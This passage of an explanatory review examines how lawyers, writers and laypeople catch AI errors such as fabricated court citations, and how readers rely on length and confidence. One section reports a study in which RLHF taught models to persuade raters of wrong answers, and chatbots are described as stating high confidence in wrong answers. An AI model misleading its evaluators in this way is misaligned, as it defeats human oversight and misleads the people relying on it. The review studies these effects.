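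eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) mentions a similar ruling from eight days before Mata, Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association, in which a plaintiff without a lawyer had filed several fake citations and quotations. People with and without legal training were making the same mistake from the start.

### Looking up a case

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, divide citation errors into five types. The table lists them with what a person needs to catch each one:

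| Error | What the check requires |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A database lookup |
| The reference leads to a different case from the one named | A database lookup |
| The page number is wrong | The opinion, with its official page numbers |
| The quotation isn't in the opinion | The text of the opinion |
| The case doesn't support the claim | The text of the opinion and an understanding of it |

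One of their examples shows how a lookup works. A brief written before AI was in wide use cited "Vela v. City of Houston, 216 F.3d 659 (5th Cir. 2001)". According to the citation, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued the opinion in 2001, and it starts on page 659 of volume 216 of the Federal Reporter, third series. Someone who opens that volume at that page won't find Vela. Searching for the name leads to page 659 of volume 276, so the lawyer had got one digit wrong. If a chatbot had invented the case, the search for the name would have failed too.

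A layperson can learn to do this quickly. Legal experience helps a little. Publishers number the volumes in order, so a lawyer might notice that a volume is too early for the stated year. A specialist might also be surprised that she has never heard of a supposedly important case. But no lawyer knows every case, so an unfamiliar name doesn't prove that a case is fabricated.

Access to records matters more than legal training. Liu and colleagues point out that many opinions are available only through Westlaw and Lexis, the main commercial databases, and some aren't available even there. A person who searches a free database and finds nothing can't tell whether the case is fake or just missing, and treating every missing case as fake would produce many false alarms. Canada has a free database, CanLII, that covers every jurisdiction in the country, so courts there can reasonably expect people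 without lawyers to check that a case exists.

A made-up quotation from a real case is harder to catch than a made-up case, because the real case will turn up in a search. The checker has to open the opinion and look for the words, but this takes more patience than legal knowledge.

### Reading the case

In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a US public defender described a typical misstated authority. A lawyer asks an AI tool from Westlaw or Lexis whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the courts are split and cite a real case as one in which the court accepted the defence under certain conditions, when the court did not.

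A lookup wouldn't catch this error, because the name, volume, court and year all match. The checker has to read the opinion and work out its holding, the point of law the court settled to decide the case. Suppose the opinion contains the words "temporary insanity", but only where the judge summarises the defendant's argument, and the court upheld the conviction because the defendant raised that argument too late. A layperson who searches for the phrase will find it and may feel reassured, but a lawyer should notice that the court never decided whether the defence exists.

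A source can say exactly what an AI claims and still be misleading. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, put 60 questions about Indian contract law to three chatbots. One question involved a 2018 change in the law. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the change did not apply retrospectively, but it recalled that judgment in late 2024, and the issue remains unsettled. Meta AI treated it as settled and rated its confidence 10 out of 10. A careful layperson could read the 2022 judgment and conclude that the answer was right, but lawyers learn to check whether a judgment still stands.

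A lawyer's training can't help if she doesn't read the case. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing weren't real. He removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, so he presumably knew that AI makes this kind of mistake.

### Errors that courts have noticed

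The largest collection of these errors is a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started in 2025. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-fabricated material, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported a total of 2,334 cases on 23 November.

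Most of the recorded errors are fabrications. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* cites an analysis by the legal website LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. Nonexistent cases accounted for 53 percent, misrepresented cases for 26 percent and false quotations for 20 percent.

Most of the US cases involved people without a lawyer. Vaquill counted 1,492 US entries in mid-October: 885 (59 percent) involved self-represented people and 587 (39 percent) involved lawyers. LawDistrict put the self-represented share at 60 percent.

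It would be easy to conclude that people without legal training miss more errors. But an error reaches the database only if somebody uses AI, the AI makes a mistake, the person fails to correct it before filing, and the court then notices and writes about it. For either group, the expected number of entries is roughly

*N* × *u* × *p* × (1 − *h*) × *c*

where *N* is the number of filings, *u* is the share that contain citations from an AI, *p* is the share of those with a bad citation, *h* is the chance that the filer catches it in time, and *c* is the chance that it ends up in a court's decision. Legal training should mainly affect *h*, the filer's hit rate. The database shows only the final product, and the other four factors may differ between the groups too.

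The mix of error types has a similar problem, because courts can spot a nonexistent case with a quick search but have to read a real one to find out that a brief misrepresents it. If they are twice as likely to notice a nonexistent case as a misrepresented one, the observed shares of 53 and 26 percent would mean that the two errors are about equally common in the filings.

New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin told Robert that better AI models were largely responsible. The figures would also fall if misstated authority, which courts are more likely to miss, replaced fabricated authority. Charlotin adds decisions as he finds them, so the latest totals may still rise.

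### Why the number of filings matters

Comparing the groups requires at least a count of how much each one files. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) found that about 11 percent of civil cases in US federal courts from 2005 to 2022, excluding those brought by prisoners, had a self-represented party. The share rose to 16.8 percent, or 41,490 cases, in the 2025 fiscal year. *The New Pro Se*, a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, found a similar rise among plaintiffs.

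The gap between the 885 database entries for self-represented people and the 587 for lawyers is much wider after adjusting for each group's share of cases. If self-represented people account for 16.8 percent of cases, they have about 7.5 times as many entries per case as lawyers do. At the older share of 11 percent, they would have about 12 times as many.

But the database also includes state courts, which handle over 90 percent of US civil litigation and where people more often represent themselves. If self-represented people made 60 percent of the relevant filings, the two groups would have almost the same number of entries per filing. The gap between them could therefore be twelvefold or almost nonexistent, depending on the denominator.

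Differences in AI use could also explain some of the gap. If self-represented people were 7.5 times as likely as lawyers to take citations from an AI, that alone would account for the difference in the federal figures, even if both groups checked equally well. A difference that large seems unlikely if many lawyers also take citations from an AI. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96 percent of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work. However, they may have used it to summarise documents or draft emails, not to find cases for a brief.

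Shah and Levy ran a text detector on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year and found AI-generated text in 18 percent of those from early 2026, up from 1 percent in 2023. These figures combine complaints from people with and without lawyers, and the archive contains too few from people without them, so the figures can't be used to measure how much more one group uses AI than the other.

The volume of filings also affects trends in bad citations. Self-represented people brought or defended 79 percent more federal cases in 2025 than in an average year before 2023. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 more for 2026 as of May. By mid-2025, the court record of a typical case of this kind had 23.3 entries after its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. With more cases and more documents in each, the number of bad citations would rise even if people checked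 them as carefully as before.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the figures can't prove AI caused the rise in self-representation. Shah and Levy also say they haven't identified a causal effect. But comparing error rates requires the number of filings, regardless of why that number grew.

The split between the two groups differs in other countries. Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move* describes a separate database of 295 Australian cases of problematic AI use, 81 percent of which involved self-represented people. That database also counts real but irrelevant law, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the American 60 percent. Neither figure measures how many errors people caught before filing.

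### Lawyers who miss fake citations

Lawyers know how to look up a case, and most have better access to legal databases than their clients do, but some still file fake citations. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 US cases involving lawyers that were in Charlotin's database by October 2025. Of the 129 law firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices, another 39.5 percent were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two were firms with more than 1,000.

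There is no obvious reason to think that lawyers in small firms know less law. They may have fewer colleagues to check their work and less money for databases, and Pfefferkorn mentions heavy caseloads and a shortage of support staff. But she describes a profession dominated by small and solo practices, so their lawyers would probably make up most of the sample even if every lawyer were equally careful. As with self-represented people, the numbers alone don't give a rate.

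In many of the cases, the lawyer hadn't understood that AI tools could produce false results. Such a lawyer may know the law well and still see no reason to look up a citation. Tools made for lawyers don't remove this risk. Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the tool. Of these, 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved AI products from Westlaw.

Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including one whom courts criticised in four cases within 30 days. In some of these cases, the lawyer may have filed the later document before the first ruling came out. The judge's criticism, which is unusually clear outcome feedback, would then have come too late to help prevent the second mistake.

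Opposing lawyers miss fake citations too. Currier (2026) quotes a June ABA Journal report that courts had admonished lawyers for failing to identify and report fakes in their opponents' filings. These lawyers had a strong incentive to find weaknesses in the other side's brief. Some may have noticed the fakes and said nothing, but others probably never looked up the cases.

### Surveys of law students

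The comparison suggested for junior and senior programmers would also work in law. Lawyers, law students and laypeople would check the same AI-written brief for planted errors of both kinds. If the argument above is right, the groups would differ only a little at spotting nonexistent cases and much more at spotting misstated ones. John and colleagues suggest that future research examine whether professional experience reduces automation bias in law.

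In their own survey, John and colleagues asked 380 Indian law students how often they checked AI citations against a legal database. Students who had come across fake citations several times rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. The researchers suggest that students may become more careful after seeing an AI invent a case.

The opposite explanation is at least as plausible. A student who never looks up citations won't discover that any are fake, so she will truthfully report never having come across one. The 80 students in this group may have received as many fake citations as the others. The survey also relied on students' own accounts of their habits and didn't test whether they could recognise a misstated case.

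About 82 percent of the students knew that submitting invented cases to an Indian court could lead to contempt proceedings, yet 53 percent said they checked AI output only "sometimes". The chatbots' stated confidence would have been little help in deciding when to check. In the 60-question test, Meta AI got 19 answers wrong and rated its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 on all 19. The chatbots were instructed to give a definitive verdict as a senior judge, which may have made them sound more certain.

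### How often the tools make mistakes

The need for checking also depends on how often legal AI tools are wrong. The most widely cited study, by Magesh and colleagues (2025), tested research tools sold by the owners of Westlaw and Lexis. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), these tools gave false or unsupported information at rates of 17 to 33 percent, even though they retrieved real legal documents before answering. The companies have since replaced those tools, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

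Newer tests still find many errors. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems that retrieve legal texts before answering. Depending on the system and the body of law, between 8 and 48 percent of answers contained at least one claim that was unsupported or contradicted. For the best system, which used GPT-5, the rate was 8 percent on questions about a national civil code and 20 percent on questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Researchers built all eight systems, so the results don't directly apply to commercial products.

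Das and colleagues also found that questions typical of legal experts generally led to fewer errors than questions typical of ordinary citizens. In a separate set of questions written by legal experts, the systems often failed when a question contained a false assumption. For example, a tenant might ask how to use a right that the law doesn't give her, and the system might explain how instead of correcting her. Legal training can therefore prevent some errors before the system answers, because a lawyer is less likely to start from a false assumption.

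Free chatbots, which many self-represented people use, also invent citations. Liu and colleagues gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 got 6.57 percent of its citations wrong, significantly more than some earlier models. At that rate, if errors were independent, a ten-citation brief would have about an even chance of containing at least one wrong citation. This result doesn't fit well with Charlotin's view that better models explain the fall in court cases, although models newer than GPT-5.1 are now available.

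### Automated citation checking

Software can take over much of the looking up. Liu and colleagues tested this by planting errors in excerpts from real appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers used AI widely. They also included some AI-written summaries of cases. They then asked GPT-5 to find the errors, with access to legal databases and the web:

| Planted error | Share caught |
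|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 100% |
| Wrong case name | 97.1% |
| Misrepresented case | 84.0% |
| False quotation | 82.6% |
| Wrong page number | 18.2% |

GPT-5 missed most of the wrong page numbers because free databases often lack official page numbering. It caught more of the misrepresented cases than one might expect, since spotting them requires legal understanding. But the planted misrepresentations may have been more obvious than real ones, and the table shows only hit rates, not false alarms.

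False alarms appear to be common. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), the full paper on this test, gives GPT-5 a slightly different overall hit rate of 84.4 percent and an F1 score of 55.0 percent. The F1 score combines the hit rate *h* with the share of flags that are right, so that share is

*F*₁*h* / (2*h* − *F*₁)

If both figures cover the same citations, only about 41 percent of the flags were correct, and the rest were false alarms. About a quarter of the citations in the test were wrong, a far higher share than in real filings, so an even larger share of flags would probably be false in an ordinary brief.

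Someone then has to decide which of the checker's flags are correct. If the checker flags a case as nonexistent, a layperson with access to a good database can settle the question by looking the case up. If it flags a holding as misstated, she has to read the opinion and judge whether the brief describes the holding accurately, which she hasn't been trained to do.

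## Do professional writers judge AI prose better than ordinary readers?

There is no fixed answer to whether a paragraph is good, so researchers can't count hits and false alarms for quality as they can for mammograms or citations. They can count them when readers judge whether an AI wrote a text or whether its claims are true, because those questions have right answers, even if the reader never learns them. Professional writers agree with one another about quality much more than ordinary readers do. But writing skill doesn't seem to be enough to recognise AI text, and it doesn't help writers spot false claims.

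### Recognising AI text

For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer paid freelancers to judge whether nonfiction articles were written by a person or an AI. Half came from publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and an AI wrote the other half from the same headlines. On the first 60 articles, five people who often used AI for writing or editing caught 92.7 percent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the human ones. Four other freelancers caught 56.7 percent and wrongly flagged about 52 percent, which is close to guessing. They still rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, only slightly below the first group's 4.4.

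The weaker group included a writer, a transcriber and editor, and an English tutor who was also a copywriter and author, none of whom used AI much. The fourth member worked in finance and used AI every day, but not for writing. Four people are too few to settle the matter, but the accurate readers seem to have learned the habits of AI text by working with it. They recognised words that AI overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the weaker group suspected any fancy word. They also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does, while the weaker group assumed the opposite.

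This fits the idea that expertise is what people retain from past feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft knows that AI wrote it, so she learns something about how AI writes from every draft. A novelist who never uses AI doesn't get this feedback, even if she judges prose well in general.

Experience with AI text isn't always enough either. Russell and colleagues found one accurate reader among their first five, then tried ten more people with professional backgrounds in writing or editing who frequently used AI. Only four passed the screening tests. The first test used five articles that most of the original readers had misjudged, so some who failed might have done well on easier ones. Still, the 92.7 percent figure is for selected readers, not frequent users in general.

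The selected five then read another 240 articles, including some that the AI had paraphrased or written with instructions to sound human. Their majority verdict was wrong on one of all 300 articles. Individually they were less reliable. One caught at least 87 percent of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17 percent of those by OpenAI's o1-pro and none of those that o1-pro wrote with instructions to sound human. This reader took slang and contractions as signs of a human author. All these models are now old, and a reader who learned to recognize their writing may do worse with current ones.

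### Readers who preferred ChatGPT's poems

In the best-known experiments on lay readers' taste, from 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh used poems by ten poets, from Chaucer to Sylvia Plath, and imitations by ChatGPT-3.5. According to the press release *AI-generated poetry preferred to human-written verse*, 1,634 people tried to tell them apart and did slightly worse than chance. Another 696 people rated the poems on qualities such as beauty and rhythm, and those who knew nothing about the authorship tended to prefer the AI's.

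Porter and Machery suggest that people liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand. Participants more often said that the human poems didn't make sense, and some apparently mistook the poems' difficulty for a machine's incoherence. About 90 percent of participants read poetry a few times a year or less.

In *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024) accepts this explanation but denies that the poems were hard to tell apart. Davis, a computer scientist, noticed that ChatGPT nearly always wrote four-line stanzas in which neighbouring or alternate lines rhymed. A rule based on this and two other forms correctly classified about 88 percent of both the AI poems and the human ones. He devised the rule after studying those poems, but it was also right about 85 percent of the 702 poems in an anthology. A reader who knew something about verse forms could have applied it,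 yet participants with more experience of poetry did no better than the rest. Few of them were experts, and they may not have known what to look for in AI verse.

Beliefs about authorship also affect judgments of quality. According to Nature Asia's summary of the rating experiment, people gave poems lower ratings when told that an AI had written them, whether or not it had. Famous names may have the opposite effect. Davis recalls an experiment from the 1920s in which the critic I. A. Richards gave his students 13 unsigned poems. Some praised a minor poem by Alfred Noyes and were repelled by a sonnet by John Donne. George Orwell, writing about it later, thought most of them would have revered the sonnet if they had seen Donne's name.

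### Trained writers against general readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared expert and lay readers. The experts were 28 writers, nearly all from master's (MFA) programmes in creative writing. Each writer received 20 sample passages by a well-known author and a description of a scene, then wrote the scene in that author's style in up to 450 words. AI models did the same. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without being told which was which. No writer judged their own work.

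In the first round, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions as the writers. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means training it further on chosen examples. They bought the books of 30 living authors, cut them into passages and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. For each author, they then trained a separate version of the model to turn the descriptions back into passages. The table gives the chance that a reader chose the AI's passage:

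| Question and type of AI | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, instructions only | about 27% | about 57% |
| Better written, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, instructions only | about 29% | about 51% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned | 74% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results mainly as odds ratios, which make the differences look larger. Their ratio divides the odds that the AI passage wins by the odds that the human passage wins. Since one wins whenever the other loses, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds:

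OR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)]²

where *p* is the chance that a reader chooses the AI's passage. For writing quality, the trained writers' ratio in the first round was 0.13, which sounds like an eightfold preference for human work. It corresponds to a *p* of about 27 percent, so they chose the human passage slightly less than three times as often as the AI's.

The trained writers agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the writers scored 0.41 for writing quality in the first round and the general readers scored 0.08. Two trained writers disagreed on roughly a quarter of the pairs, and two general readers on nearly half. If every pair had a right answer, then by the earlier formula for disagreement, average accuracy could be at most a little under 90 percent for the writers and a little under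 80 percent for the general readers. But if tastes differ, much of this disagreement isn't error.

The writers' agreement rose to 0.67 in the second round, even though they chose the AI's passage only 58 percent of the time. They must often have agreed on the AI's passage in some pairs and the human's in others, so they share a standard other than a dislike of AI text.

In the first round, though, the trained writers may have been reacting partly to signs of AI. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97 percent of the AI passages from that round and only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. The trained writers liked first-round passages less when Pangram rated them as more AI-like, but this made little difference to general readers. The density of clichés explained about 16 percent of the effect on the writers. Some of the rest could come from writers recognising AI text and marking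 it down for that reason.

The experiment also tested a narrow skill. A 450-word passage can't show whether a writer can sustain a plot, and the human writers were imitating someone else instead of using their own voices. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may not need fine-tuning to please trained readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz from March 2026 in which 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones. That figure covers everyone who took the quiz, so it doesn't show whether professional writers chose differently.

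People also like AI versions of their own writing. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), participants wrote a paragraph giving their opinion, then edited an AI's version until they were satisfied. They preferred the AI version in 63 percent of 4,503 cases.

### Better taste or professional convention?

One view is that trained readers notice real qualities that others miss. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analyses the reasons judges gave in the same experiment. Lay judges mostly said a passage flowed well, was clear or was easy to follow. The professional writers discussed narrative voice, the characters' inner lives and how the imagery and syntax served the meaning. Davis takes this view of poetry. He thinks it is close to an objective truth that a real Whitman poem is better than ChatGPT's imitation,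 and that measurable criteria could show the real poem to be richer and more sophisticated. But he also thinks it may be perfectly reasonable to prefer the cheerful, shallow imitation.

The other view is that trained readers have learned the conventions of a profession. The judges in this experiment all lived in the United States and had also written the human passages, so judges and writers had much the same training. Their agreement may therefore come from that shared training, as when clinicians who went to similar schools misjudge the same patients. Conventions also change, so judges trained in 1950 might have chosen different passages. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who found that the slogan of American writing programmes changed from "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the following decades.

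The fine-tuning result fits both views, because a model trained on acclaimed authors' books may have learned either to write better or to write in the style that people in writing programmes admire.

After the experiment, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and told them they had sometimes preferred AI passages. Many lost confidence in their taste, and some decided that the purpose of writing lay more in process and intention than in aesthetic quality. That view is defensible, but a standard that changes once AI meets it can't be used to test whether AI writes well.

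Experts with different training would provide better evidence. If novelists, translators and magazine editors from several countries chose the same passages as the American writers, a local convention would be an unlikely explanation. Lay readers could also reread the passages over several weeks without hearing any expert's opinion. If the experts are noticing something real, some of these readers should come to prefer the experts' choices. If preferences changed only after a creative writing course, convention would be the more likely explanation. Davis's measurable criteria would help less, because using them requires deciding that richness matters more than clarity, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

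For some writing, the reader's reaction is the outcome. A publisher who wants a popular romance will learn from sales whether readers like it, and an editor's opinion before then is only a forecast. In the first round, the trained writers' preferences would have been a poor forecast, since they usually chose the human passage and general readers more often chose the AI's. But the researchers asked the writers which passage was better written, and they might have answered differently if asked which one the public would like.

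### Whether the claims are true

Skill at judging prose doesn't help with false content. "The drug halved the number of deaths" and "The drug doubled the number of deaths" are equally well written. An editor who knows nothing about the drug can't tell which is true, but a cardiologist who writes badly might spot the false one at once.

Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, because it didn't seem to be an important clue for their readers, who judged articles on many subjects. They had asked the AI to quote relevant experts, and it often made the experts up. Someone called Emily or Sarah appeared in 63 percent of GPT-4o's articles in the first experiment and 70 percent of Claude's, but only one of the five accurate readers noticed such names. Others found the quotations suspicious because all the speakers sounded alike. They were right to be suspicious, but a better writer,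 human or AI, could have given the invented speakers different voices.

In a later experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use names from the human-written articles. A reader who looked up one of these people might find that she existed and feel reassured, even though the AI had invented her quotation. To discover that, the reader would have to find the original interview or ask the person quoted.

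Good editors check quotations and ask for sources, which protects against false claims in a way that taste does not. An editor who improves only the style could even do harm by smoothing out a clumsy sentence that might have made a reader check the claim.

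## What do people judge by when they lack domain knowledge?

Readers who can't check an answer's claims still have to decide whether to believe it. They can see how long it is, how well it reads, how sure it sounds, how it is laid out and whether it cites anything. In experiments, people respond to these surface cues, but this hardly helps them tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Extra time and a search engine help with some questions, though non-experts often don't know which fact to look up.

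### Why people rely on surface cues

Suppose a homeowner who knows nothing about foundations gets two opinions on a crack in her wall. One is a ten-page report with measurements and references to building standards, and the other is a note saying the wall looks fine. She has good reason to prefer the report, because someone ignorant of foundations would have struggled to write it. When a person writes something, its length, technical language and references are signs of effort and knowledge.

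Length, fluency and references were never perfect signs of quality. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) cites research in which readers found longer peer reviews more persuasive even when they contained the same information. These signs are weaker still with a chatbot, because it can write a ten-page report in a minute without anyone having inspected what the report describes. Its wrong answers can be as long, fluent and well referenced as its right ones, and a cue that is equally common in both can't help anyone tell them apart.

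### Length and confidence

Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people can judge an AI's answers from its explanations. In their first experiment, 122 people in the United States each read 40 questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

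The researchers also recorded each model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, which chatbots don't normally show. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50 percent for guessing.

| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
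| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 78% | 59% |

The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, but little of this information reached the readers. Readers were also overconfident on the multiple-choice questions. With GPT-3.5, their confidence differed from the model's accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

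The choice of questions may explain some of the overconfidence. The study included more questions that the models were unsure of than a random sample would have, so GPT-3.5 got only 55 percent right. People who expected its usual performance would have trusted it too much, but that doesn't explain why they could barely tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers had the models vary the length and tone of their explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had about 115 words and its short ones about 34. A third kind of response had no explanation, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54 percent on the measure in the table with long explanations and 57 percent with none.

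In one of the physics questions, a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the two then have the same velocity. When told to sound sure and be brief, it wrote that velocity is conserved in collisions. A physics student would know that this is false, because collisions conserve momentum, not velocity. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader who knows no physics would mainly notice that one explanation sounds confident and the other cautious.

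### Readers who accepted wrong answers

Medical advice is a more serious case. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated doctors' answers and both accurate and inaccurate answers from an AI. The average trust score was 4.26 for the accurate AI answers, 4.06 for the inaccurate ones and 3.85 for the doctors' answers. They also considered the inaccurate AI answers about as complete as the doctors'.

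Participants trusted the accurate AI answers slightly more than the inaccurate ones, but the ratings overlapped heavily. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen accurate answer would have outscored a randomly chosen inaccurate one only about 56 percent of the time, close to what Steyvers and colleagues found. We can't tell from the scores which features people relied on. Rating an answer as trustworthy is easier than acting on it, so patients might be more careful with their own health.

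People with some training in the field can also miss errors. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) found errors in 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. They then gave 12 people with programming experience up to eight of the questions, each with ChatGPT's answer and a human's. The participants could search for documentation, and all of them tested at least some code, but they still failed to recognise 39 percent of the wrong answers.

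Seven of the 12 participants said that ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations had made them believe wrong answers, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. Familiarity with a topic was not significantly related to missing ChatGPT's errors, but a study this small could have detected only a large effect. Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer about a third of the time, and in 77 percent of those cases it was wrong. Five of its eight answers were wrong overall, so there is no sign that participants favored the correct ones.

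Kabir and colleagues also counted words in 2,000 pairs of answers. Compared with the human programmers, ChatGPT used about 24 percent more causal words, such as "because", and about 10 percent fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps". This style makes an answer seem reasoned and certain even when the code is faulty. The answers came from GPT-3.5, so the error rates are out of date, but newer models can write in the same style.

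### Training on human approval

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind the raters preferred. When raters can't check the content, a model can earn higher ratings either by being right more often or by being more convincing when it is wrong.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether this happens in practice. People judged a model's answers before and after RLHF, and the researchers compared their verdicts with known correct answers. After RLHF, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percent on a question-answering test and 18 percent on programming tasks. The researchers used ordinary training methods and did not try to make the model deceptive. The experiment used models from 2024 or earlier,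 so it can't show how large the effect is today.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that RLHF might also explain why models sound more certain than their internal probabilities warrant, because people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Another possible cause is that language models write text in sequence, so once a model has stated an answer, the most likely continuation may be an argument for that answer, whether or not it is right. They did not test either explanation.

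Training of this kind can also make a useful cue useless. Suppose a model's careful answers contain more references than its careless ones, and raters start to favour references. The developer then trains the model to add references to every answer, and readers can no longer use them to spot the careful ones.

### What scientists check

Experts look for different things than people without domain knowledge do. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) observed ten scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center as they tested a question-answering system on papers they had written. Each scientist wrote 12 questions about three papers and talked through the answers. They compared the system's numbers, equations and figures with those in the papers, and one wrote misleading questions to see whether the system would go along with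 them. All ten found answers that misinterpreted a paper.

Many of these checks required knowledge that the answer didn't contain. One scientist asked what a diffractive optic is, and the system replied that it modifies light through processes such as reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. The reply stays on topic and sounds technical, but it doesn't list diffraction. The scientist pointed out that such a device works by diffraction, as its name suggests. Eight scientists also noticed answers that missed a paper's main point. A reader who didn't know the paper couldn't have detected the omission from the answer alone.

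Yet only one of the ten set out to check whether the citations were correct. Another noticed a citation error by chance, because it was in the scientist's own name. The researchers then gave everyone a checklist of 34 questions about possible errors. According to their summary table, eight scientists found false citation details with its help, although only five are named in the text.

Checking citations takes little scientific knowledge. In an earlier round of tests, the system had invented journal names and cited page 13 of a ten-page article, an error that anyone with the article could have found. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists didn't know how often AI makes up citations and had too little time to check them. Some lawyers who filed fake cases had also skipped a check that a layperson could have done. A non-expert with a checklist might therefore catch errors that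 an expert overlooks.

The study had no group of non-experts, so it can't show how much the scientists' knowledge helped. The scientists were also unusually well prepared, since few people get to check an AI's account of their own work. The system used an older open model, Mixtral, and current models may make fewer of these mistakes.

### Can time and a search engine replace expertise?

Results on the GPQA test suggest that non-experts can find it very difficult to make up for missing domain knowledge by searching online. The test contains 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34 percent right, despite an average of more than 30 minutes of unrestricted web access.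 People who had or were working toward a PhD in the field got 65 percent, or 74 percent after discounting questions they later identified as flawed.

Random guessing on GPQA would get 25 percent of the questions right. If people guessed whenever they couldn't work out the answer, the outsiders worked out about 12 percent of the questions and the experts about 53 percent. But GPQA is an extreme case by design, and it asks people to find an answer. Checking an answer that an AI has already given may be easier.

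In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 answered 75 percent of the questions correctly, and the participants knew that it was usually but not always right. After reading each answer, they researched it online for about 20 minutes. Roughly half the participants also received guidelines in which GPT-4 listed questions to look into, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word.

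People with the guidelines were right 73 percent of the time, and people without them 74 percent. After about 16 hours of research each, they did no better than if they had accepted every answer, which would have scored 75 percent.

Researching GPT-4's answers also made participants more confident in them, including the wrong ones. This happened even in a group of 39 who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think people may have become surer of an answer whenever they confirmed any part of it. For example, a chatbot might describe a patient's anatomy correctly and then recommend the wrong operation. A reader who looks up the anatomy would feel reassured without having checked the recommendation.

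The guidelines may have failed because knowing what to look up takes expertise. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts judged that at least one of its suggested questions would probably lead a non-expert toward the truth. But they considered only about 40 percent of the suggestions useful, and the participants had no good way to tell which ones.

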